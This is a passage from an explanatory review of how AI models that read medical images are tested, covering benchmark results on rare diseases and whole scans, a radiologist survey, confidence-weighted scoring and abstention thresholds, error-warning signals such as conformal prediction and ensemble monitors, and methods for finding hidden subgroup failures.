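On the routine cases, seven of the ten models did better on common diseases than on rare ones when they had only the history. With images, the four commercial models again did better on rare diseases. None of these reversals is firm evidence, because the routine set had only 31 rare cases and the two sets used different official lists to define a rare disease, one American and one Chinese. Judging by the published margin for all 360 cases, the margin of error for o3's score on the 31 rare cases would be roughly 0.36 points either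 way.

The comparison between picked images and whole scans is more reliable, because the patients are the same. The researchers turned each scan into a video, typically with 163 frames in total per patient. They gave the models either every frame or one in five. All eight models that could take every frame scored 5% to 31% lower than they did with the picked images. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54 with every frame, no better than with the history alone.

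Wu and colleagues infer that the models can't find the important slices by themselves. This is probably part of the reason, but video compression may also have removed fine detail. In the earlier chest CT test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when given the most slices, perhaps because extra slices help more with a search for many findings than with a single diagnosis.

The average also doesn't show how much individual answers changed. When GPT-4o received every frame instead of the picked images, its score rose in 110 of the 360 cases and fell in 129. A hospital that changed only the format of its images could keep nearly the same average accuracy and still get different errors in different patients.

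The routine cases came from a private archive, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data. The researchers have since released the cases so that others can test and compare newer models, but future models may train on them.

### Radiologists' experience with a brain-bleed detector

Evidence from daily work comes mainly from specialised tools. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in an American network that reads scans remotely. The radiologists had access to CINA, a classifier cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration that marks possible bleeding on head CT scans.

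| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| The tool identifies most bleeds | 32% |
| It rarely misses important bleeds | 43% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 34% |
| I trust the tool when it agrees with me | 51% |
| I trust it when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% |
| I examine a scan less thoroughly when the tool calls it negative | 6% |
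| The tool should stay in use | 29% |

In written comments, radiologists blamed many of the tool's false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and on streaks or blur from movement. Some results arrived after the radiologist had dictated the report, so a later warning could contradict a signed report. One radiologist feared that the tool could "frame" them, and about a third felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it.

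A tool can prevent a missed bleed only when it disagrees with the radiologist, and almost nobody trusted it in those cases. Radiologists who don't trust the alarm may still look at the scan again, which would be enough to catch a miss. About 35% agreed that the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift.

These answers are opinions, so they can't be converted into sensitivity or specificity. When bleeding is rare, even an accurate classifier produces more false alarms than true ones, so radiologists may remember it as inaccurate. They may also fail to notice that they examine a scan less carefully after a negative result. Neuroradiologists were more likely than others to say the false alarms weren't worth the time (52% against 24%), perhaps because they gain less from help with a task they know well.

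### Patients who upload their own images

A chatbot's accuracy also depends on how patients use it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes tests in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did much worse when volunteers asked for help in their own words. The volunteers did worse with a chatbot than with a Google search. These tests used text questions; with images, a patient can also choose the wrong slice or crop out the part that matters.

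The deployment studies in Thailand and American teleradiology cover specialised classifiers used by professionals. They do not measure how often patients upload scans to chatbots, document any harm from such uploads, or prospectively test a general-purpose model on patients' images. AMIE's main study used actors rather than real patients. This evidence therefore does not establish how reliable frontier models are in everyday use.

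### Why reports of errors do not give an error rate

Collecting reports of chatbot mistakes would not answer that question. The number of published reports depends on

uploads × error rate × share of errors that somebody notices and publishes.

Estimating an error rate from published reports of errors requires knowing both the number of uploads and the share of errors that become public. Thirty reports could come from a million uploads with a 1% error rate, if 0.3% of the 10,000 errors are published, or from 100,000 uploads with a 30% error rate, if 0.1% of the 30,000 errors are published.

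A missed disease is also harder to notice than a false alarm. A patient told that a lump may be cancer will probably see a doctor, who can correct the mistake, but a patient told that it is harmless may stay at home. If a doctor finds the cancer a year later, perhaps no one will connect it with the chatbot's answer.

The same problem can distort a hospital's own records. Suppose a model reads scans from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 40 ill patients and 95 healthy ones. If doctors check only the flagged scans, they find the 95 false alarms but none of the ten missed patients, whose scans are among the 865 that nobody checked. The model's sensitivity therefore appears to be 100%.

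The later Thai study avoided this because retina specialists looked at every image, including those the system labelled healthy. A hospital that can't afford this could check a random sample of the negative results. But misses are rare, so the sample must be large. A random 10% of the 865 scans would contain one of the ten misses on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

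## Confidence, abstention and warning signals

Checking a random sample of a model's answers is inefficient because most of them will be correct. Doctors could find more errors with the same effort if they knew which answers were doubtful, either from the model's stated confidence or from a separate program that monitors it. A model could then abstain on difficult images by declining to diagnose them or handing the case to a human.

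### RadLE 2.0

The first version of Radiology's Last Exam did not let models express doubt. RadLE 2.0, which the same group released in July 2026, lets them express it and counts it in the score. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the test, in which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Each model rates its confidence in its diagnosis from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct diagnosis given with high confidence earns the full 10 points, an equally confident wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points.

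The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A model could close that gap by replacing about 23 fully confident errors with "I don't know". The radiologists earned less than half of the possible points, so they too must have been wrong or less than fully confident on many cases.

Claude Fable 5 led only on this confidence-weighted score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, nearly level with the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on handover, an index that combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Three invented models show how this can happen, if every answer is fully confident:

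| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 70 | 0 | 65% | 600 | 65% |
| B | 115 | 40 | 45 | 57.5% | 750 | 74% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 110 | 40% | 700 | 89% |

Model A has the highest accuracy because it always guesses, and accuracy doesn't penalise a wrong guess. Model B gets fewer cases right but has the best score because it makes 30 fewer errors. Model C is the most reliable when it answers, but it leaves more than half of the work to a human. Muse Spark 1.1's handover result may also reflect a tendency to decline to answer. The Decoder reports that Meta had recently cut the model's rate of invented answers nearly in half, and that the rate fell because the model declines more often.

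Under the same scoring, a model can double its score by abstaining, without any better medical knowledge. A model that is right on 120 of 200 cases and always fully confident scores 1,200 − 800 = 400 points. If it abstains on half of the 80 cases it got wrong and answers everything else as before, it scores 1,200 − 400 = 800, which is higher than Claude Fable 5's score.

However, abstaining helps only if it removes more errors than right answers. If the model abstained on 40 random cases, it would lose about 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and its score would fall to 320. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better by answering fewer cases. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

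### The threshold for answering

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, G the gain from a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. The expected value of answering is pG − (1 − p)L, and abstaining is worth zero. Answering is therefore better only if

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(G + L).

In RadLE 2.0, a right answer at full confidence gains as many points as a wrong one loses, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Few patients would accept that threshold for a suspected cancer. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is 90%, and at 19 times it is 95%. With a ninefold loss, the model that was right on 120 cases would score −6,000 if it answered everything and −2,400 if it abstained on half its errors, both worse than abstaining on every case.

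When a model abstains, a specialist has to read the image and the patient has to wait. If handing over a case carries a penalty of H, the threshold falls to (L − H)/(G + L). With G = 10, L = 90 and H = 20, it is 70%. A remote clinic with no radiologist might therefore reasonably accept a model's answer in cases that a large hospital would refer to a specialist. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) traces this trade-off between error and abstention to the "reject option" that C. K. Chow described in 1970.

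A symmetric scoring rule gives a model little reason to use the middle of the confidence scale. Suppose the four levels above zero gain 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points for a correct answer and lose the same amounts for a wrong one. Every level then beats abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 50%, so the best strategy is to claim full confidence above 50% and abstain below it. To reward honest use of a middle level, the loss has to rise faster than the gain as confidence increases. If a middle level gained 6 points or lost 2, it would beat abstaining above 2/8, or 25%. Full confidence would add 4 points to the gain and 8 to the loss, so it would beat the middle level only above 8/12, or 67%.

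The formula needs a value for p, which nobody can observe for a single patient. The warning signals below are all substitutes for it:

| Signal | What it measures | Access to model internals | Assumes new cases resemble old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number a model writes next to its answer | Not needed | Yes, once a hospital fixes a cut-off |
| Agreement over repeated runs | How often the model repeats its answer | Not needed | Yes, once a hospital fixes a cut-off |
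| Distance in feature space | How far an image lies from reference images | Needed, unless another encoder takes the model's place | No, but it assumes that unusual images cause more errors |
| Conformal prediction | Which diagnoses remain plausible at a chosen error rate | Usually needs the model's output probabilities | Yes, and its guarantee depends on this |
| Agreement among independent models | Whether other models reach the same answer | Not needed | Yes, for the data that trained the other models |

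### Stated confidence

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a model's answer if its stated confidence is at least a chosen threshold and otherwise refers the case to a clinician. They showed eight open-weight models single slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether each slice contained a tumour or gross abnormality. The slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour (1,206 slices), and 100 healthy volunteers (2,682 slices). Of the patients' slices, 840 showed marked tumour or treatment-related change.

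The researchers tried every possible cut-off on the patients' slices after seeing the results, which favours the models. Even so, no cut-off brought any model's error rate on accepted answers to 5% or below. At a limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. At a limit of 20%, Qwen3.6-27B could keep 58% and Gemma-4-12B could keep 48%.

Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. It averaged 96.9% when the model correctly reported an abnormality and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. Confidence in "no" answers averaged 90.5%, whether right or wrong. Accepting every "yes" answer regardless of confidence would have kept 52% of the patients' slices within the 20% limit, more than any confidence cut-off did.

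The researchers use a formula to separate the two effects. Let q be the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ the average confidence of "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV the positive and negative predictive values. The part of the covariance between confidence and correctness that comes only from the choice of answer is

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV).

The rest of the covariance reflects whether a model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones of the same kind, and a useful gate depends on this. On healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so PPV is 0 and NPV is 1, and the expression is negative for any model that states "yes" more confidently. On the patients' slices, "yes" answers were right more often than "no" answers, so the expression is positive for the same model. The correlation between confidence and correctness did have opposite signs in the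 two groups for all eight models, although for some it was close to zero.

Testing a gate on healthy people can therefore make a poor model look safe. InternVL2.5-8B had an error rate below 5% on the volunteers without abstaining, but it missed 58% of the patients' abnormal slices. The error rate among "yes" answers also depends on the share of slices that are abnormal. Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong 17% of the time on the patients' slices, 70% of which were abnormal. If only 10% had been abnormal, 81% of its "yes" answers would have been wrong, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

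Confidence was also a poor warning signal for small lesions. Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity was nearly twice as high for the largest lesions as for the smallest, but its average confidence was only slightly higher, at 96% compared with 95%.

Some of the models' apparent errors may not be real, because the labels came from outlines based on several types of MRI image, and an abnormality may have been invisible on the slice shown. When the researchers retested four models on large lesions and on slices far from any marked area, still no cut-off met the 5% limit. None of the eight is a frontier model, but several leading commercial models also gave many highly confident wrong diagnoses in RadLE 2.0.

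Other studies of medical images report similar overconfidence. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an earlier test of brain MRI, models averaged 82% to 97% confidence in their wrong answers. The chest X-ray audit also found that models that ignored the image were highly confident in wrong answers. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun (2026) tested three families of open models, ranging in size from 2 to 38 billion parameters, and found that neither larger models nor different prompts solved the overconfidence problem. Byun recommends adjusting the models' confidence afterwards, using cases with known answers.

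Such an adjustment can make the confidence figures more accurate without improving the choice of which answers to accept. If a hospital learns that answers at 95% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it can relabel them as 60%. But if the order of the answers stays the same, each cut-off, once relabelled in the same way, accepts the same cases as before. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

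Training a model to state its uncertainty may do more. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) presents a training method that gives right and wrong answers more distinct confidence levels, so that models abstain more often on harder question sets. After this training, MedGemma gave a recommendation in about 74% of cases on a relatively easy set, and nearly all its recommendations were correct. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for well-calibrated confidence, and reports substantially better calibration for written X-ray reports. Hospitals can't apply such training to a closed frontier model unless its developer allows it.

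Human readers are poorly calibrated too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, describes a study in which professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly but remained very confident. MIT Jameel Clinic's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* reports that radiologists tend to be overconfident when they write "very likely" and underconfident when they write "possibly". The benefit of referring doubtful cases to a doctor therefore depends on how well the doctor reads those cases.

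### Agreement over repeated runs

A user can also ask the same question in several separate conversations and count how often the most common diagnosis appears. If four conversations out of five give the same diagnosis, the agreement is 80%. Different wordings of one diagnosis have to count as the same answer. Asking five times costs five times as much as asking once.

Comparing a model's answers across repeated runs can reveal an unstable guess, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. In the first Radiology's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored only 30%, although the marks for its answers were fairly consistent across three runs. If a model misses the same kneecap fracture in every run, the agreement will make its wrong answer look reliable.

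A steady total score is also weak evidence that individual answers are steady. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (November 2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro three times on the original 50 cases. It scored 29.5, 26 and 30 points, an average of 57%, between the trainees' and the radiologists' results. The researchers call this performance stable, but totals this close could occur even if many individual answers changed. If the model had an independent 57% chance of answering each case correctly in every run, the standard deviation of the total would be only √(50 × 0.57 × 0.43) ≈ 3.5 points.

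*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested a related method, which averages a model's confidence over the original question and ten rewordings, on five open-weight models. The questions came from three medical image datasets: SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray), PATH-VQA (tissue images) and GMAI-MMBench (many image types). The method's AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.61 and 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5. The average probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer did slightly better, at 0.63 to 0.66, and needed no extra runs, but a chat window doesn't show those probabilities.

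### Distance from the training data

The methods above look at the answer, but a detector can also look at the image alone. The detector compares the image's features, f, which are the numbers that an encoder produces from it, with those of many reference images, which ideally come from the model's training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

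where μ is the average of the reference features and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. If the reference images average 100 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 10, an image at 130 has a distance of 3. The detector flags an image if it lies farther out than, say, 99% of the reference images.

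Outsiders can't calculate this distance for a closed frontier model because they have neither its encoder nor its full training data. A hospital could instead use an open encoder and its own past X-rays, but the distance would then show whether an image was unusual for that hospital, not necessarily for the model.

Even a perfect detector of unusual images would miss some errors and flag some images that the model read correctly. Suppose a model reads 1,000 images, of which 100 are unusual. It misreads 30 of the unusual images and 90 of the 900 ordinary ones, so it is three times as likely to misread an unusual image. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unusual images catches 30 of the 120 errors, or 25%, and also flags 70 images that the model read correctly.

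The pneumothorax and wrist studies found many such errors on ordinary X-rays. A small lesion changes few pixels and may barely change the model's features, while a different scanner or a metal implant can change them greatly without hiding the disease.

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study shows the opposite problem. Neither network trained on X-rays from a single hospital did significantly worse on those from Indiana. A detector sensitive to differences between hospitals might still flag almost every Indiana X-ray, which wouldn't help a doctor choose which ones to check.

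Khanmohammadi and colleagues also used internal features, but to predict errors directly. They tested four probes, small networks that estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The probes had been trained only on questions about everyday photographs. On medical images, their AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, so even the best probe predicted errors only modestly well.

The researchers also replaced the medical images in GMAI-MMBench with unrelated everyday photographs. If a model still gives the same answer after the replacement, a good warning signal should show lower confidence in that answer. None of the four probes did. Confidence did fall with a simpler method, which asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to being correct.

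### Conformal prediction and certified thresholds

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of diagnoses that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital has 99 cases with known diagnoses and wants a rate of 90%. For each case, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right diagnosis. It then takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

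The guarantee holds because, if the new patient resembles the earlier ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all the scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right diagnosis is on the list. The length of the list suggests whether the model can answer, as with a single diagnosis, or a human should, as with eight.

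This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new scanner or a new disease breaks this condition. The 90% is also only an average over patients. If 90% of patients are easy and their lists are right 95% of the time, the lists for the other 10% could be right only 45% of the time and the guarantee would still hold.

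A related method, Learn-then-Test, suits models that give one answer. It uses labelled cases to find a confidence threshold above which the error rate is very likely to stay below a set limit. Strict limits require many labels. A hospital that tests one threshold and finds no errors needs 59 labelled answers above it to be 95% sure that the true error rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049. Testing many thresholds, or finding any errors, raises that number.

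Khanmohammadi and colleagues used this method to measure how many answers a hospital could accept without review. With one guarantee covering all five models and a limit of 20% errors, a hospital using the best of their nine confidence measures could accept 11.5% of the answers on SLAKE, 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench and none on PATH-VQA. At a 10% limit, it could accept no answers with any of the measures. It could accept more when the guarantee covered a single model. On SLAKE, at the 20% limit, it could accept about half of the answers from each of the three most accurate models.

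For local training, the researchers used half of 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions to retrain a probe and the other half to set its threshold. This raised the share of accepted answers across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%, but still nothing qualified at 5%.

Shortcuts for choosing the threshold were unreliable. Accepting every answer with at least 80% confidence exceeded the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure where this rule accepted any answers. Using the threshold that had just met the limit on labelled cases, with no safety margin, exceeded it in 14 of 36 combinations. The certified thresholds exceeded it in 1 of 20 combinations.

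Several questions about the same image can also make a test look larger than it is. SLAKE has 11.6 questions per image on average, so its 2,094 questions cover about 180 images. When the researchers counted images instead of questions as the independent cases, they could not accept any SLAKE answers using any of the measures without local training. A hospital that wants a guarantee for new patients should count patients instead of images, since several images of one person are not independent either.

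### Agreement among independent models

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for AI tools that detect bleeding inside the skull. The monitor uses five neural networks of different designs, trained on a public collection of 18,370 head CT scans. For each new scan, the tool and the five networks separately classify whether there is bleeding. The monitor counts how many networks agree with the tool and uses that count to indicate whether the radiologist should have more, less or unchanged confidence in the tool's result. It doesn't need access to the tool's internals, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product.

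The researchers, who work at Stanford, tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own hospital with a commercial tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration:

| | All five networks agreed with the tool | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Tool wrong | 138 | 454 |
| Error rate | 8.5% | 34.9% |

The tool's error rate was four times as high when at least one of the five networks disagreed with it as when all five agreed. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* states that the monitor failed to detect an error in only 4% of cases, but that percentage counts all scans, including those the tool read correctly. All five networks agreed with the tool on 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%.

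Most of these 138 errors were probably missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues list 21 of them as positive for bleeding and 117 as negative. Their counts match the study's total of 1,315 scans with bleeding only if these labels describe the tool's answer, not the patient's condition. If so, the tool and all five networks missed the same 117 bleeds. The researchers found that the shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that looked like bleeding, such as calcium deposits or tumours.

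Independent errors would rarely coincide like this. If each network independently had a 20% chance of repeating any given error by the tool, all five would repeat it only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Even networks with different designs don't err independently when the bleeding is equally faint for all of them.

Partial disagreement doesn't always trigger a warning either. The monitor lowers confidence in a finding of bleeding if at least three of the five networks disagree with the tool, but it lowers confidence in a finding of no bleeding only if all five disagree. More than 138 errors therefore probably receive no warning.

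A lower threshold would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms, which matter most where bleeding is rare. Fang and colleagues estimated the monitor's effect at several rates of bleeding, assuming that radiologists correct every error it flags. For scans that the tool called negative, the monitor improved accuracy by 3.4% relative to the tool alone if 30% of patients had bleeding, and 1.1% of scans received a false alarm. If 5% had bleeding, accuracy improved by 0.41% and 1.4% of scans received a false alarm. They conclude that the extra reviews are not worthwhile at the 5% rate. But that conclusion gives equal weight to an unnecessary second look and a corrected error, and a missed bleed can kill a patient. By the threshold formula, a hospital that assigns a much greater loss to a miss could reasonably accept the false alarms.

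Extending this method to a frontier model would be difficult. The five networks answer one yes-or-no question, whereas a frontier model can name any disease. Even for that one question, they needed thousands of labelled scans, with benefits levelling off after about 10,000. A hospital could train monitors for a few dangerous findings or compare the answers of several frontier models. Comparing answers needs no training, but all seven systems in ClinEdge failed the same eleven cases, so agreement between models can also be falsely reassuring.

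## How to search for cases a model will misread

Warning signals miss many of the confident errors a model makes during use. A hospital can also look for the model's weaknesses beforehand, using images whose diagnoses are already known. Testing the model on a random sample of past scans is a poor way to find rare failures.

### What a random sample can miss

Suppose a model reads 200 random scans without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. The test therefore can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%, or 750 errors in 50,000 scans. As a rule of thumb, a test of n cases with no errors can't rule out an error rate of 3/n.

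Rare diseases are a bigger problem. A disease seen once in 2,000 scans has less than a 10% chance of appearing in that sample. Even 10,000 scans would include only about five cases. If the model missed three of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 15% to 95%. If it missed all five, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice.

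Targeted searches find more errors per image because they sample the kinds of cases where errors are likely to be common. For the same reason, their results don't directly give the error rate in ordinary patients.

### Named traps with matched controls

An expert can start with a specific reason a model might fail, then collect images where that reason applies and similar images where it doesn't. The model and some human readers answer the same questions about both sets. The suspected weakness is worth pursuing if the model's accuracy drops much more than the human readers' accuracy on the images where the reason applies.

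Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, used unusual anatomy as the trap, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one. They collected 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, covering seven types of image. The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys are visible. Three medical students and 25 models took the test, including these:

| Reader | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Loss (points) |
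|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 6.9 |

GPT-5 misread about 56% of the unusual images and 20% of the typical ones, so the trap nearly tripled its error rate. Gemma 3 4B misread 63% of the unusual images and 56% of the typical ones. Without the typical images as controls, the trap would have seemed much more effective on Gemma than it was.

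A common mistake is for an expert to find a case that fools a model but misjudge why it does. Mayer and colleagues attribute the models' errors to a bias toward normal anatomy. When the kidneys were fused, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. About 88% of GPT-5's errors on unusual images matched the answer for typical anatomy. Some of this agreement is automatic, because when a question about an unusual image asks whether the heart points left or right, the only wrong answer is the typical one. About 69% of the students' errors also matched the typical answer.

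Changing the prompt is a better test of the explanation. When Mayer and colleagues told models that rare variants were possible, accuracy on the unusual images rose by 4 to 14 points for every model compared except one, which got worse. Expectations therefore probably cause some of the errors, but adding a sentence to the prompt did not close the gap. More reasoning made little difference, and when frontier models could answer "unsure", they did so on only 2.5% of the unusual images.

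A trap that misleads one kind of model may not mislead another. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), a guide to finding errors in medical AI, states that AI doesn't share the human tendency to overlook a second abnormality after finding the first. That may hold for specialised classifiers, but the missed second fractures in ClinEdge suggest that multimodal models do share it. Sharma and colleagues also chose their ClinEdge cases by named traps, but they had no matched controls, so they can't show that the traps caused the failures.

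### Sampling by disease, scanner and patient group

A hospital that isn't looking for a particular kind of error can divide its archive into groups, or strata, by type of disease, scanner or patient. It draws the same number of cases from each stratum, so that rare strata are well represented, and compares the error rates. To estimate the overall error rate, it weights each stratum by its share of real patients. If the model misreads 5% of a stratum that contains 98% of patients and 50% of one that contains 2%, the overall rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.9%, whereas an unweighted average would give 27.5%.

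Testing every combination of characteristics quickly requires too many images. Ten types of fracture, four scanners and six patient groups make 240 combinations, and testing 30 cases of each would require 7,200 X-rays. Testers usually vary one characteristic at a time, which can miss a weakness that appears only in, say, elderly patients imaged on one portable machine.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls one version of this method schema completion. A radiologist lists the clinically important subtypes of a disease in advance and labels every test image by subtype. The researchers applied this to a specialised classifier that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, and found that it detected only 90.0% of the subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, one of the types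 that cross the neck of the thigh bone.

When an apparent weakness in a model turns out not to be real, the cause is usually bad labels. On MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, another classifier had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. But only 60% of the X-rays with this disease were labelled abnormal, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been correct answers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make labels derived from those reports unreliable for such findings.

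Stratified sampling also requires records of the characteristics that matter. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, examined what appears to be the same hip-fracture classifier in more detail. They had no record of the exact scanner models or the patients' ethnicity, so they couldn't test the effect of either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns more generally that developers don't always have records of the characteristics behind clinically important failures.

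### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Hidden stratification is the presence of unrecognised subgroups within a labelled class. The 2019 study introduced the term and gave an example from chest X-rays labelled as pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed a classifier's errors and noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. After labelling the drains, the researchers found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. This gap was not apparent from the overall AUC of 0.87 because 80% of the cases had a drain. Patients without a drain are often untreated, so the classifier did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

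Error auditing requires only a list of the model's errors, some cases it read correctly for comparison, and an expert to look for patterns. But the expert can easily overlook a subgroup that is rare or has no obvious visual sign.

Software can suggest subgroups for the expert to examine. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took all test images with the same label and collected the features that the classifier computes just before its output. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the images by similar features, separately into two, three, four and five clusters. For each number of clusters, they chose the two clusters, each with more than 100 images, that differed most in error rate. They then selected the pair whose centres were farthest apart for a radiologist to inspect.

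Clustering the images worked well for pneumothorax. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Clustering found little on MURA, a dataset of bone X-rays. Metal implants appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, even though the classifier's accuracy on images with implants was very different from its usual accuracy.

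*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a later search, using similar methods, that rediscovered the chest-drain problem and suggested a new one, in which a classifier used ECG cables as a cue for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. Its results also suggest that a previously reported accuracy gap between men and women arose because one sex had drains more often. A hospital that compared accuracy only by sex would have found the gap but not this explanation.

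Some high-error groups are hard to interpret. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a search of CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection. Among ill patients, the images sampled from the high-error group were all frontal views, and among healthy patients they were all left-side views. The view may have caused the errors, or it may only be correlated with a different mix of diseases. A tester would need to compare both views of the same patients to find out.

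Clustering can also miss a weakness. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that neural networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how an image was taken. If those differences have largely disappeared from the features, clustering can't reveal them, even if they still cause errors. With a closed frontier model, testers would again have to rely on an open encoder, which may group images in ways unrelated to the model's errors.

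### One hundred subgroups and five false alarms

The more subgroups a tester examines, the more will look bad by chance. If a model has no real weakness and a tester checks 100 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, about five will produce a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Small subgroups can have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model misreads 10% of images of every kind, and a tester examines 100 subgroups of 20 images each. About four of the subgroups will have an error rate of 25% or more. Clustering programs make such false alarms more likely because they search for the groups with the most errors and always return some, even when the model is no worse on one kind of image than another.

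One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so that each of the 100 subgroups needs a p value below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses more of the real weaknesses. It is usually better to retest the flagged subgroups on new cases. Suppose that five of the 100 subgroups are truly weak and that the test detects 80% of real weaknesses. The first round flags about four real weaknesses and five false ones. After the second round, about three real weaknesses remain, and the expected number of false ones falls to about 0.25.

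Liu and colleagues advise testers to treat subgroup results as leads and confirm them in a large enough sample. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues defend using very small subgroups in their hip-fracture study because an audit is meant to find possible dangers rather than prove an effect.

### Changing one feature of an image

When a search suggests that a feature causes errors, a tester can check this directly by editing the feature. This requires images that the model reads consistently and a way to change the feature without altering the signs of disease. As a control, the tester makes a separate edit of similar size to an irrelevant part of the image. A radiologist who doesn't know which images have been edited then checks that the images look realistic and that the diagnosis still holds. The tester submits all versions to the model several times and compares the answers.

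A tester could erase the chest drains from 100 X-rays of pneumothorax that a model had diagnosed correctly. If the model changed its answer on 22 of them, and on six after a control edit elsewhere in the image, erasing the drain would have raised the rate of changed answers by about 16 percentage points.

The earlier experiments with swapped side markers and damaged images measured the size of an effect, but they don't show what share of suspected features matter.

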